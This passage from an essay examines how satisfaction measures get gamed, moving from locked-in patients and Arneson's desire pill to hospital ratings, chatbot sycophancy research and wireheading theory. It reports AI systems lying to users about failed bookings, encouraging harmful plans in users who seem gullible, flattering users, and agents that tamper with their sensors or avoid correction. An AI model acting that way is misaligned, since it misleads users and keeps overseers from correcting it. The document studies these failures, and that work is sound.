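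Researchers can partly correct for scale norming by asking people to rate the same invented lives, which shows how strictly each person scores. When Viola Angelini and colleagues did this in ten European countries, Denmark fell from first place to fifth in satisfaction. Studies of patients have generally found small shifts in how strictly people score. These shifts can go in either direction, and people whose lives improve seem to become stricter, which makes their progress look smaller than it was. Scale norming is therefore a reason to distrust small changes in satisfaction, but it probably can't explain a large recovery.

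Lowered standards are harder to measure, because researchers need some other sign of what people care about. Haybron cites studies in which dialysis patients reported normal levels of satisfaction but said they would give up half of their remaining years to have working kidneys again. He suggests that they still cared about the same things but had lowered their standards. They may instead have overestimated how much better they would feel with working kidneys.

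### People who can move only their eyes

Locked-in syndrome is the most extreme test. It usually follows a brainstem stroke. Patients are fully conscious but can't speak or move, though most can blink and look up and down. Healthy people tend to dread it. Jacob Gipson and colleagues found that 35.8% would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were in this state, and another 38.9% were unsure.

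Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found that patients' psychological wellbeing was mostly similar to the questionnaires' reference scores. Caregivers and health workers tended to rate it lower than the patients did. However, between 27% and 68% of patients, depending on the study, had had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia.

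The best-known of these studies, by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues in 2011, is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that 72% of the 65 patients said they were happy, 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships, and only 7% wished for euthanasia. But 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and only 21% spent most of the day on activities they thought important. These patients may have been content with their lives without thinking them worth prolonging.

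A Polish study helps separate the explanations because it used two very different scales. For *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (2019), Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues interviewed 19 people left locked in by a motor neurone disease. Most answered by blinking or looking at letters on a screen, and each interview took three to four hours.

One scale ran from −5, the worst time of the patient's own life, to +5, the best. Because memories fix both ends, patients should be less able to shift the meaning of this scale than that of an ordinary one. The median answer was +1, and eight of the 19 patients scored below zero. On the other scale, patients named the five areas of life that mattered most to them and rated their satisfaction with each. The median was 66 out of 100, and 17 of the 19 scored above 50. A patient who used to name sport and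 now names family will score higher on this scale for that reason alone. The results were better on the scale that lets people change what counts, as one would expect if part of the recovery consists of changed priorities.

Changed priorities can still be real, and the patients' choices suggest that theirs were. Seventeen of them had a feeding tube and a ventilator attached through the windpipe, and all 17 said they would choose both again, which is hard to explain as a habit of rating their lives generously. But Polish law gave them no way to have the ventilator switched off, so they had good reason to accept it.

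The sample may also be unusually contented. The team contacted the caregivers of 103 patients, but only 25 replied, and every patient in the study lived with their main caregiver. Follow-up studies have a similar problem. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 67 patients in 2007 but only 39 in 2013. Nearly three quarters of the 39 reported a stable or better quality of life, but those who had died or dropped out may have been doing worse.

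Some of the recovery is surely real adjustment. Yoshiki and colleagues found that patients did better if they had communication devices or had recovered some speech, and being able to talk to your family greatly improves your life. Patients also did better the longer they had been locked in, which all three explanations would predict.

### The Stoic and the pill

The Stoics would have objected to treating lowered standards as cheating. Epictetus told his students not to ask for things to happen as they wished, but to wish for them to happen as they do. Seneca thought that being able to enjoy a meal of barley and crusts was the highest kind of pleasure. On their view, someone who is miserable about plain food is mistaken about what is good, and correcting the mistake makes them wiser as well as more satisfied. This is the opposite of whimsicality, because the Stoics held that only virtue is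 good, whatever anyone thinks. They would have thought both Plant's philosopher and his would-be king were wrong.

People who aren't Stoics can agree with part of this. A man who stops minding that his neighbour has a better car becomes more satisfied and loses nothing worth having. His circumstances haven't changed, but it would be strange to say that he had gamed anything.

But in 2006 the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would change his desires. He supposes that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. After taking the pill, he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so he would be more satisfied for the rest of his life. He would not be deceived about anything. He could remember Sam, know exactly what the pill had done, and be glad he took it.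 The awareness claim does not help here, because he has nothing left to find out.

Most people would think that Arneson had lost something and that the man with the envied neighbour had not, but it is hard to say why. The reason can't be that one of them used a drug, since a sect could have the same effect on Arneson by talking to him. And the gay man who can't stop believing that his relationships are wrong might have excellent reasons to take a pill that removed the belief.

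Asking people afterwards doesn't help, because they would all approve of the change. If Arneson then took a second pill that restored his old desires, he would probably think the first had been a terrible mistake. A survey would record high satisfaction at every stage.

Asking them beforehand works better. Arneson loves Sam and doesn't want to stop, but the gay man wants to be rid of his belief, and people who study Stoicism usually want to be calmer. Some philosophers therefore hold that satisfying the desires people already have is good, but giving them new desires just to satisfy those has no value. On this view, the pill harms Arneson no matter how satisfied it makes him.

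But people are often wrong beforehand about how a change will affect them. If their earlier wishes always decided the matter, the contentment of many locked-in patients would count for nothing, because they would once have said they would rather die. One can answer that healthy people don't know what the condition is like and would wish differently if they did, whereas Arneson knows quite well what television is like. Still, many good changes are ones that nobody wanted in advance. For example, a five-year-old who has no wish to become an accountant may grow up to enjoy being one.

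Stoic teaching differs from the pill partly because it offers reasons. A Stoic teacher argues that a better car isn't worth envying, and students can examine the argument and reject it. The pill gives Arneson no reason to think any less of Sam.

It also matters whether anything better was still available. Epictetus's handbook begins by separating what is up to us from what is not. A locked-in patient who can't recover movement gives up nothing by no longer longing for it, but Arneson gives up a marriage he could have kept. The women in Andhra Pradesh also lost something by accepting their water supply, because people who are content with dirty water don't campaign for clean water. One can test whether people stopped wanting something only because it was out of reach by making it available and seeing whether they want it again. The women changed their minds once it seemed that something could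 be done.

Someone trying to raise people's satisfaction often has some control over whether their lives improve. For example, an official who has decided not to pay for a pipeline can truthfully tell a village that no clean water is coming, and then send a Stoic to teach the villagers to accept it.

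## What happens when an institution or an AI system is rewarded for satisfying people?

The villagers can at least argue with the Stoic, because they know someone has come to change their minds. People often get no such warning. Suppose a hospital pays bonuses to the doctors whose patients are most satisfied. Over the years, it may end up with doctors who are better at medicine or doctors who are better at being liked. The second outcome can happen without anyone planning it, because the hospital pays for whatever raised the ratings, and the doctors may sincerely believe they are getting better at their jobs.

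This makes the awareness claim harder to rely on than in Maya's case. A colleague could find her employer's invoice, but a hospital that has drifted into charming its patients has no secret to leak. Companies train AI models in much the same way. They have a model write many answers, score them, and adjust the model to write more like the ones that scored well. If flattery scores well, the model becomes more flattering, even if no one at the company wanted that. Each user sees only a pleasant answer and has no blunter version to compare it with.

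### Hibbard, Powell and the "satisfaction centers"

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then freeze what these machines had learned and use it to reward more intelligent machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy.

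In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) made the target more specific, proposing that the machines value people's expressions of "long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure". One reason was the paradox of hedonism. The other was that letting people express their own wellbeing respects their freedom better than a formula would.

A machine rewarded for satisfying people needs a model of what causes lasting satisfaction, and it has to give enough weight to the future. AI researchers usually handle the second requirement with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each year of delay. If the factor is 0.5, a point of satisfaction in ten years counts for about a thousandth of a point today, so the machine will please people now even if they suffer later. If the factor is 0.99, the same point counts for about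 0.9 of a point today.

In June 2006 Hibbard defended his ideas on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, having by then added several safeguards. The machine would average people's happiness, so that it gained nothing by changing how many people there were. It would also count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people would not raise the average. Robin Lee Powell, another member, thought the plan would fail immediately anyway, because the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that he meant life satisfaction, not ecstasy. Powell replied that the machine could just as well leave the "satisfaction centers", "or whatever", switched on.

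In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) responded that people whose pleasure centres were permanently switched on would not seem satisfied with life to most of us. The people who do seem satisfied are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy intelligent conversation. He argued that the machine would recognise satisfaction as we do, so it would gain nothing from Powell's electrode.

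Powell and Hibbard each assumed that the machine had a different concept of satisfaction. For Powell, satisfaction is a brain state, and the machine can count anything that produces it as a success. For Hibbard, it is what we see in someone else's life when they seem satisfied. That includes work and love, so he has more or less written the shared-cause claim into his definition.

This is a reasonable answer to the electrode, but it lets other people's impressions decide who is satisfied, and Hibbard had chosen satisfaction partly because it let people speak for themselves. Observers might overlook the satisfaction of a perfectly content hermit and attribute it to a lonely man with a good job and a full diary. The answer also doesn't rule out subtler manipulation. Maya's drugged coffee left her at her desk and among her friends, and she would seem satisfied to any onlooker, so Hibbard's machine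 could drug her coffee too.

Powell also complained that the machine would act on what makes people happy, not on what they say they want. Hibbard replied that the machine would take what people say into account, because speech is a very important part of how they express emotion. That might protect someone who objects to having their brain altered. But if the machine altered it anyway, the person might then say they were delighted and keep saying so for decades.

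### Could the machine learn what satisfaction is?

Yudkowsky criticized Hibbard's 2001 proposal in a draft book chapter, asking whether a powerful machine that had learned to value smiles would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He had also dropped the idea of keeping the machine's recognition of happiness fixed, and now wanted it to keep relearning from people what happiness looks like.

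Yudkowsky (2006) replied on the mailing list that telling two things apart is different from classifying them the way someone else would. A superintelligent machine could obviously see that a smiley differs from a face, but its training examples might not determine whether it put them in different categories. He illustrated this with a possibly untrue story about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly on the researchers' photographs and no better than chance on the army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds.

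In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calculates how many concepts a machine could learn from labelled pictures. A 256 by 256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts every picture into one of two groups, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, but after a million examples there would still be far too many to count, and which one a machine learns depends on how it generalises.

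Three days after Yudkowsky's email, Hibbard answered that people face the same problem and still agree about most things. He argued that if a machine is intelligent enough and is rewarded for agreeing with people when it learns categories, it will learn the human consensus on what counts as a smile, a human or a satisfied life. He admitted there would be borderline cases.

Hibbard seems to have been largely right on this point. Today's language models have learned from ordinary text what people mean by a satisfied life. If you ask one whether a man who lies in bed with an electrode in his brain is living such a life, it will give about the same answer as an ordinary person would.

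Yudkowsky's second argument applies even if the machine learns the concept perfectly. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile and start copying them. Hibbard had suggested in 2004 that people's agreement should train the machine's idea of happiness, but Yudkowsky thought that a powerful machine would then mass-produce things that say "Yes, that's happiness!" One reader of the essay added that a machine able to foresee its future power would behave well at first mainly to fool its programmers. The official with a budget of 12 similarly improved lives only until better technology made the lever cheaper.

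This argument is weaker against life satisfaction as Hibbard described it, because nobody can wire a person into having a marriage and a worthwhile job. A machine that rewarded itself only for real examples of such lives would have to produce them. The difficulty is making its reward depend on those lives rather than on some signal that usually accompanies them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute where Yudkowsky worked, pressed this point in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard had said that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A con artist, for example, can understand very well what his victims want without trying to give it to them.

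In the same dialogue Hibbard listed some difficulties of his own, including that people's preferences change with experience, so propaganda works on them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an extreme case in which a very powerful machine has the goal of satisfying human desires. They argue that it would probably find it easier to rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than to build a utopia. Their reasons are that a person's desires often contradict each other, so no world could satisfy all of them, and that different people want things they can't all have. Rewiring everyone to want only to lie on the ground would remove both kinds of conflict.

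People rewired like this would not be mistaken about anything. Like Arneson after his pill, they could know what had happened to them and be glad of it. Hibbard's onlookers would still object that they don't call this a satisfied life, but the machine could rewire the onlookers too.

### Patients' ratings

No hospital or company can do that to people. Most of them also aim at *satisfaction with a service*, a customer's judgement of a hotel, a doctor or a conversation with a chatbot. This is much narrower than life satisfaction, and the two are only weakly related. In Prati's Swiss data, even people's satisfaction with their health only weakly predicted their later satisfaction with life, and a pleasant hospital stay presumably matters less than health does.

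Service ratings should be easier to game than life satisfaction because they have fewer causes. Patients can tell whether a doctor listened to them, but often not whether the doctor prescribed the right drug. A doctor who wants a better rating may therefore do better to work on bedside manner, or to prescribe antibiotics when a patient with a cold asks for them.

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals more if they do well on its patient survey, according to the *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*. Health plans also use satisfaction surveys to set doctors' incentive pay, according to beSpacific's *The Cost of Satisfaction*, a post about the best-known study of spending and outcomes among satisfied patients.

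*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults. It had two years of data on each person and, for about 36,000 of them, records of deaths through the end of 2006. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter made fewer emergency department visits, but they spent about 9% more on health care, had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, and had a 26% higher death rate.

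The numbers don't fit very well with the obvious explanation, that doctors please patients by giving them more treatment and some of it kills them. *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, a MetaFilter discussion, quotes the doctor Brenda Sirovich, who found it worrying that the effect on deaths was so much larger than the effect on hospital admissions. If extra treatment caused the deaths, one would expect the opposite. *Satisfied to Death*, a letter by Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), suggested several methodological reasons for the result. It is easy to think of one. People who are seriously ill see more of their doctors and may come to like them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for how healthy patients were, but a survey can't capture everything a doctor knows about a patient's chances.

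Other studies link satisfaction to better outcomes. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* used later years of the same survey, with 10,157 adults, and again found that satisfied patients spent more, but they also had better physical and mental health. The review *Elements of patient satisfaction* cites research in which patients who were satisfied with their hospital care and discharge were less likely to return within 30 days. The *Primer* reports that when patients had major operations such as heart bypasses and hip replacements, Medicare paid $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with high satisfaction scores, mostly because those patients needed less care afterwards.

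Surgical patients may be in a better position to judge, since they find out within weeks whether they can walk. All these studies compare satisfied patients or hospitals with dissatisfied ones. In ordinary circumstances, satisfaction seems to track good care fairly well but inconsistently. The studies don't compare doctors before and after they started being paid for good ratings, so they provide little evidence of how much gaming the payments cause.

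### National statistics

A government with a satisfaction target would have more ways to game it than a hospital, because it also runs the survey. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (2007), the economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer, who had studied happiness for years, argued that governments should not try to maximise it. They expected governments to manipulate a national happiness figure, as they had manipulated other figures that politicians care about. Governments had made unemployment look lower by no longer counting some of the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. Several European countries had used creative accounting to get their deficits under the 3% limit for joining the euro.

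Frey and Stutzer thought governments would be even more tempted to manipulate happiness figures, because there are so many ways to measure happiness. A government that can't improve one figure can start quoting another. If life satisfaction is falling while people report more smiling and laughing, a minister can cite only the increase in smiling and laughing.

They also expected respondents to game the survey. Respondents who know that their answers affect policy have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who wants more money for their region might say they are miserable. This worry seems a bit overstated, since one answer among thousands changes almost nothing and most people won't bother to lie for that. A trade union or political party that told its members how to answer could have more effect.

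Frey and Stutzer were reasoning from other statistics, and I know of no clear case of a government caught faking its satisfaction figures. But some ways of raising those figures would be hard to call faking. Gallup made Americans' ratings of their lives more accurate by steering their attention away from politics before asking. A ministry could make the same change to get a higher number, and its statisticians could honestly defend it.

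The awareness claim doesn't protect against this kind of gaming. When a government changes the questions or drops prisoners from the sample, nobody becomes more satisfied, so nobody has a false judgement to correct. A voter who finds out may trust the government less, but the published figure doesn't change. Frey and Stutzer's remedy was not to use happiness research to set targets. They wanted researchers to publish what they find about the causes of happiness, and citizens to debate it and vote.

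### Chatbots and the thumbs-up button

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under an answer. In April 2025 ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

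OpenAI thinks several changes in the update combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it had done well in automatic tests and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured flattery.

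This is one company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI doesn't say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Still, it shows how gaming can happen without anyone planning it. The users who tried the model weren't lying, and OpenAI was trying to give them what they liked. The warning came from testers whose job was to judge the model by some standard other than whether they enjoyed it.

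OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Hibbard had made the same correction twenty years earlier, for much the same reason. The change is probably an improvement, but long-term satisfaction with a chatbot is still satisfaction with a service. A user may come back every day for two years because the chatbot is useful or because it flatters them.

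Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced worse behaviour on purpose. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. At first, the model behaved well in almost every setting. In one setting, users asked it to book travel, but the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal something, and the model learned to give it.

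Most people would not reward a chatbot for that, so the team ran a version in which only 2% of users did, and gave those users a background suggesting they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Looking at averages could miss this kind of gaming, since 98 out of 100 users would have nothing to report.

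The team tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The model was tiny by today's standards and the users were programs, some of them quite unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show what this kind of training can do when ratings are easy to game, but not how often real users give such ratings.

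Two later studies looked at real people. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues had about 1,600 participants read or discuss personal conflicts with AI models, some of which flattered them. People who got flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated those answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two academic groups, used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could leave people *disempowered*. People are disempowered, in the study's sense, when they believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The first two are close to the opposites of what Sumner requires, which is that satisfaction be informed and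 autonomous. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The team then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to disempower them, and this was true for all three types. In such conversations, Claude might confirm that a user is being persecuted, declare a user's partner a narcissist, or write a user's romantic messages word for word.

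A smaller number of cases showed signs that the harm had actually happened. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, and most of them kept those beliefs. But people who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or adopted its value judgements, gave ratings well below average. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

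This is roughly what the awareness claim predicts. Satisfaction fell sharply among people who saw what had gone wrong but persisted among those who didn't. However, the software identified the people who saw the problem partly by looking for expressions of regret, so their low ratings are not very surprising. The study also doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more restrained answer, and people who give thumbs ratings may not be typical. The finding about false beliefs is more informative, because the method didn't guarantee that those people would be pleased.

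Companies usually train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores as the reward rather than relying on raw clicks alone. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude answer each up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random. The model therefore didn't favour disempowering answers, as users appeared to, but using it didn't make them less common either.

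### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

If people rate bad advice highly because they don't yet know how it will turn out, an obvious remedy is to ask them to rate it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that help people shop.

Liang and colleagues start from the idea that a rating given straight after a conversation is partly a prediction. Someone who has just bought a television on a chatbot's advice rates the advice by how good they expect the television to be, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by lying. The lie no longer helps if the buyer rates the advice after using the television. The researchers call the first kind of rating foresight and the second hindsight.

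Waiting for real purchases would be slow and expose people to real losses, so the team simulated them. A larger language model played the customer, chose a product, learned how it had turned out, and rated the conversation. The simulation could be wrong about the outcome, but the part that produces the outcome doesn't have access to what the chatbot told the customer. The chatbot gains nothing from false praise because praising the simulated television can't make it turn out better.

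To find out whether customers were really better off, the team needed a measure that didn't depend on ratings:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks a feature that the customer needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product ÷ the price paid

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, and the two 8K models cost $800 and $1,000. Buying the $800 model scores 1, and buying the $1,000 model scores 0.8. Buying a 4K television scores −1, however cheap it is.

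As a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its simulated customers became steadily more satisfied while their true benefit fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that televisions had 8K screens when they didn't. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and benefit rose together.

They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants got a shopping list with a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return what they had bought.

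| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people were equally satisfied with both chatbots, although one left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. Once they knew the truth, their ratings of that chatbot fell by more than a point. This is probably the clearest evidence in this debate that people become less satisfied when they learn that their satisfaction rested on a deception. But the participants were rating a service, they had no stake in defending their purchase, and the truth was a plain fact about a screen. Someone who has left a spouse on a chatbot's advice may be much slower to conclude that the advice was bad.

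The remedy also didn't work for people who bought nothing. They got no further information, so they couldn't tell in hindsight if a chatbot had talked them out of a good television. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which discouraged people from travelling when it couldn't book their tickets, might do quite well under this system.

Longer-term advice is harder still. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. If someone changes careers, for example, a model would have to predict how their next ten years will go and how satisfied they will be with them. It would also have to predict how their life would have gone if they hadn't changed careers, because most people who do never find out.

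Shopping was also a convenient test because the researchers decided in advance what each customer needed. A chatbot that advises real people can change what they think they need. Suppose it persuades a customer, perhaps correctly, that nobody can see the difference between 8K and 4K, and sells them a 4K television. The customer finds the television exactly as described and gives the chatbot 5 out of 5 in hindsight. The sale scores −1 on Liang and colleagues' measure, but only because they wrote down the 8K requirement before the conversation started.

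## Do artificial agents game a satisfaction signal even when it does not serve their goal?

The shopping chatbots needed a customer to give them a high rating, whether or not they told the truth about the television. An artificial agent that could write its own rating would not need the customer. Whether it would rate itself depends on what its designers built it to pursue.

Suppose a machine looks after a village's water supply. A sensor measures how pure the water is, from 0 to 10, and currently reads 5. The machine can do one of two things:

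| Action | Sensor reading afterwards | Purity of the village's water |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the filter | 8 | 8 |
| Put the sensor in a jar of clean water | 10 | 5 |

A *signal-maximising agent* picks the action with the highest expected reading, so it uses the jar. A *goal-judging agent* predicts what each action would do to the water and compares the results by the goal it has now, which is clean water. It replaces the filter. The two agents agree about all the facts, including that the jar would produce a reading of 10. (Words such as "goal" and "agree" are shorthand here for what a program stores and computes.)

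### Agents that take over their own sensors

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

One of them maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observations. The box can set that reward to 1 for good. Let *r* be the average reward the agent expects without the box, and *p* its confidence that the box exists. Using the box is worth more than *p* per step, and leaving it alone is worth less than *pr* + (1 − *p*), so the agent will use it at the latest when

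*p* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*)

An agent that averages 0.5 without the box switches to it by the time it is 67% sure, and one that averages 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be, so a higher average without the box delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

Having a goal does not stop an agent from gaming its signal if the goal is about observations. An agent that aims to *see* a reading of 10 will use the jar too. An agent that tries to predict its observations will feed itself something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

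Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and receive information about the world. It could know everything about the box and still keep using it, so it is a clear counterexample to the awareness claim, at least for agents of this kind.

### Agents that care about the world

Six years after his exchange with Powell and Yudkowsky, Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent uses its actions and observations to build a model of its environment, then judges how good things are in that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but is confident are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he cares about the dogs rather than the sight of them, he would avoid anything that left him with a false picture of how they are, though he can still watch a film because he knows it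 is make-believe.

Hibbard also works through a small example with three hidden variables, each true or false. The agent observes two of them and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables follow a fixed pattern, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the pattern breaks. The agent can replace its observations with any values. Doing so earns no extra points, since points depend on the third variable, and it makes the agent's later guesses worse because it can't see when the pattern breaks. He proves that this agent will not alter its observations.

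The proof depends on the agent needing those observations. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to observe, so it would have no reason either to use the box or to avoid it.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, raises a more serious problem. An agent's reward signal is part of the world, so the agent's goal can be to make that signal high. Such an agent can have an accurate model, judge every plan by its present goal, and still choose to delude itself. Hibbard replied privately that such goals differ in spirit from the ones he had in mind. That seems fair, but people can have goals like this. Someone who mainly wants peace of mind could be fully informed about a satisfaction pill, judge it by their present aims, and take it.

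Agents may also be able to change their goals. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward for rocks and a penalty for diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has two tiles that switch the rewards and penalties when the agent steps on them.

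An agent that maximises its reward signal makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything. A second agent evaluates the future using its current reward function and foresees that a correction would change what it does later, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third agent also uses its current reward function but plans as though that function will never change. It has no incentive to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

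Judging by present goals therefore protects bad goals as well as good ones. The rock collector is a bit like a sect member who won't talk to outsiders in case they change his mind. The design that accepts correction also works only under certain conditions. For example, if others can see the agent's reward, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

In an online essay, Tomasik (2014) says the two basic kinds of agent differ in whether they judge a change to themselves from before or after it. Suppose an agent could rewrite its code so that it always reported the maximum reward. A signal-maximising agent judges the rewrite by the score it would have afterwards, while a goal-judging agent uses its current standards and sees that it would stop pursuing its goal. Tomasik tentatively expects sophisticated AI systems to be goal-judging, but he says he isn't sure.

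### How much is the goal-judging agent like Maya?

A goal-judging agent refuses in advance to put its sensor in the jar. The awareness claim is about people like Maya, whose satisfaction someone else has already raised. To compare the cases, suppose a vandal puts the agent's sensor in the jar at night. The agent reads 10 and, with no other evidence, concludes that the water is pure. Its goal does not protect it from a false model. In a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard points out that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

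If the agent receives a photograph of the jar, it should discard the reading and go back to thinking the water is a 5. Maya should react to the invoice in the same way if the awareness claim is true. But if the vandal instead changes the agent's goal so that it cares only about the reading, the photograph makes no difference. The agent is then like Arneson after his pill. Its behavior fits the awareness claim when someone has given it a false belief, but not when someone has changed what it wants.

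People are also less consistent than this agent. Tomasik mentions those who turn to their favourite news source to debunk a troubling fact. They protect a pleasant belief instead of accepting a true one, which an agent that judges by its goal would avoid.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a case in which knowing the cause of a pleasure spoils it. They use "happiness" in an unusual sense, for how much better things turn out than the agent expected:

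happiness = (reward − expected reward) + discount × (change in expected future reward)

Their example is Alice, who gets an injection every morning as part of a drug trial. She doesn't know whether it is a placebo or a drug that feels wonderful but harms its users in the long run. One morning she feels intense pleasure and infers that she is getting the drug. If the pleasure is worth 2 points more than she expected, the expected value of her future falls by 10 points, and the discount factor is 0.9, then her happiness is 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.

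This only partly matches the mechanism behind the awareness claim. Alice is unhappy because the drug will harm her, and a harmless drug would have been good news. By this formula, Maya should be delighted to learn that her coffee is safe and will always be free. The formula also gives higher happiness to agents with lower expectations. Daswani and Leike show that an agent that always expects the worst has positive happiness at every step, though it would never act sensibly.

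These studies leave aside whether such agents experience anything. No one has shown that any agent in this section feels satisfied or has an opinion about its life, and when researchers call one "satisfied" they are describing a number. Experiments with them can show how a goal or a way of learning leads to gaming, but not how people react when they find out about it.

### A reward that runs out

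Some of Olds's rats pressed their pedals for as long as they physically could, and every press rewarded them. Food, by contrast, becomes less rewarding as an animal fills up. AI researchers have proposed giving agents rewards that work more like hunger. If an agent can gain only a fixed amount, it has little reason to do anything extreme to get more, and it should gain little by gaming the reward. Life satisfaction scores have a limit too, since nobody can answer above 10.

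In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a limit prevents gaming. Agents learned two small computer games by trial and error. In both, an agent has to pick up a key and unlock a door. It then has to reach a goal in DoorKey, or pick up a ball in KeyCorridor. The agent has 640 steps to finish DoorKey and 270 to finish KeyCorridor. A win earns up to 1 point, and slower wins earn less.

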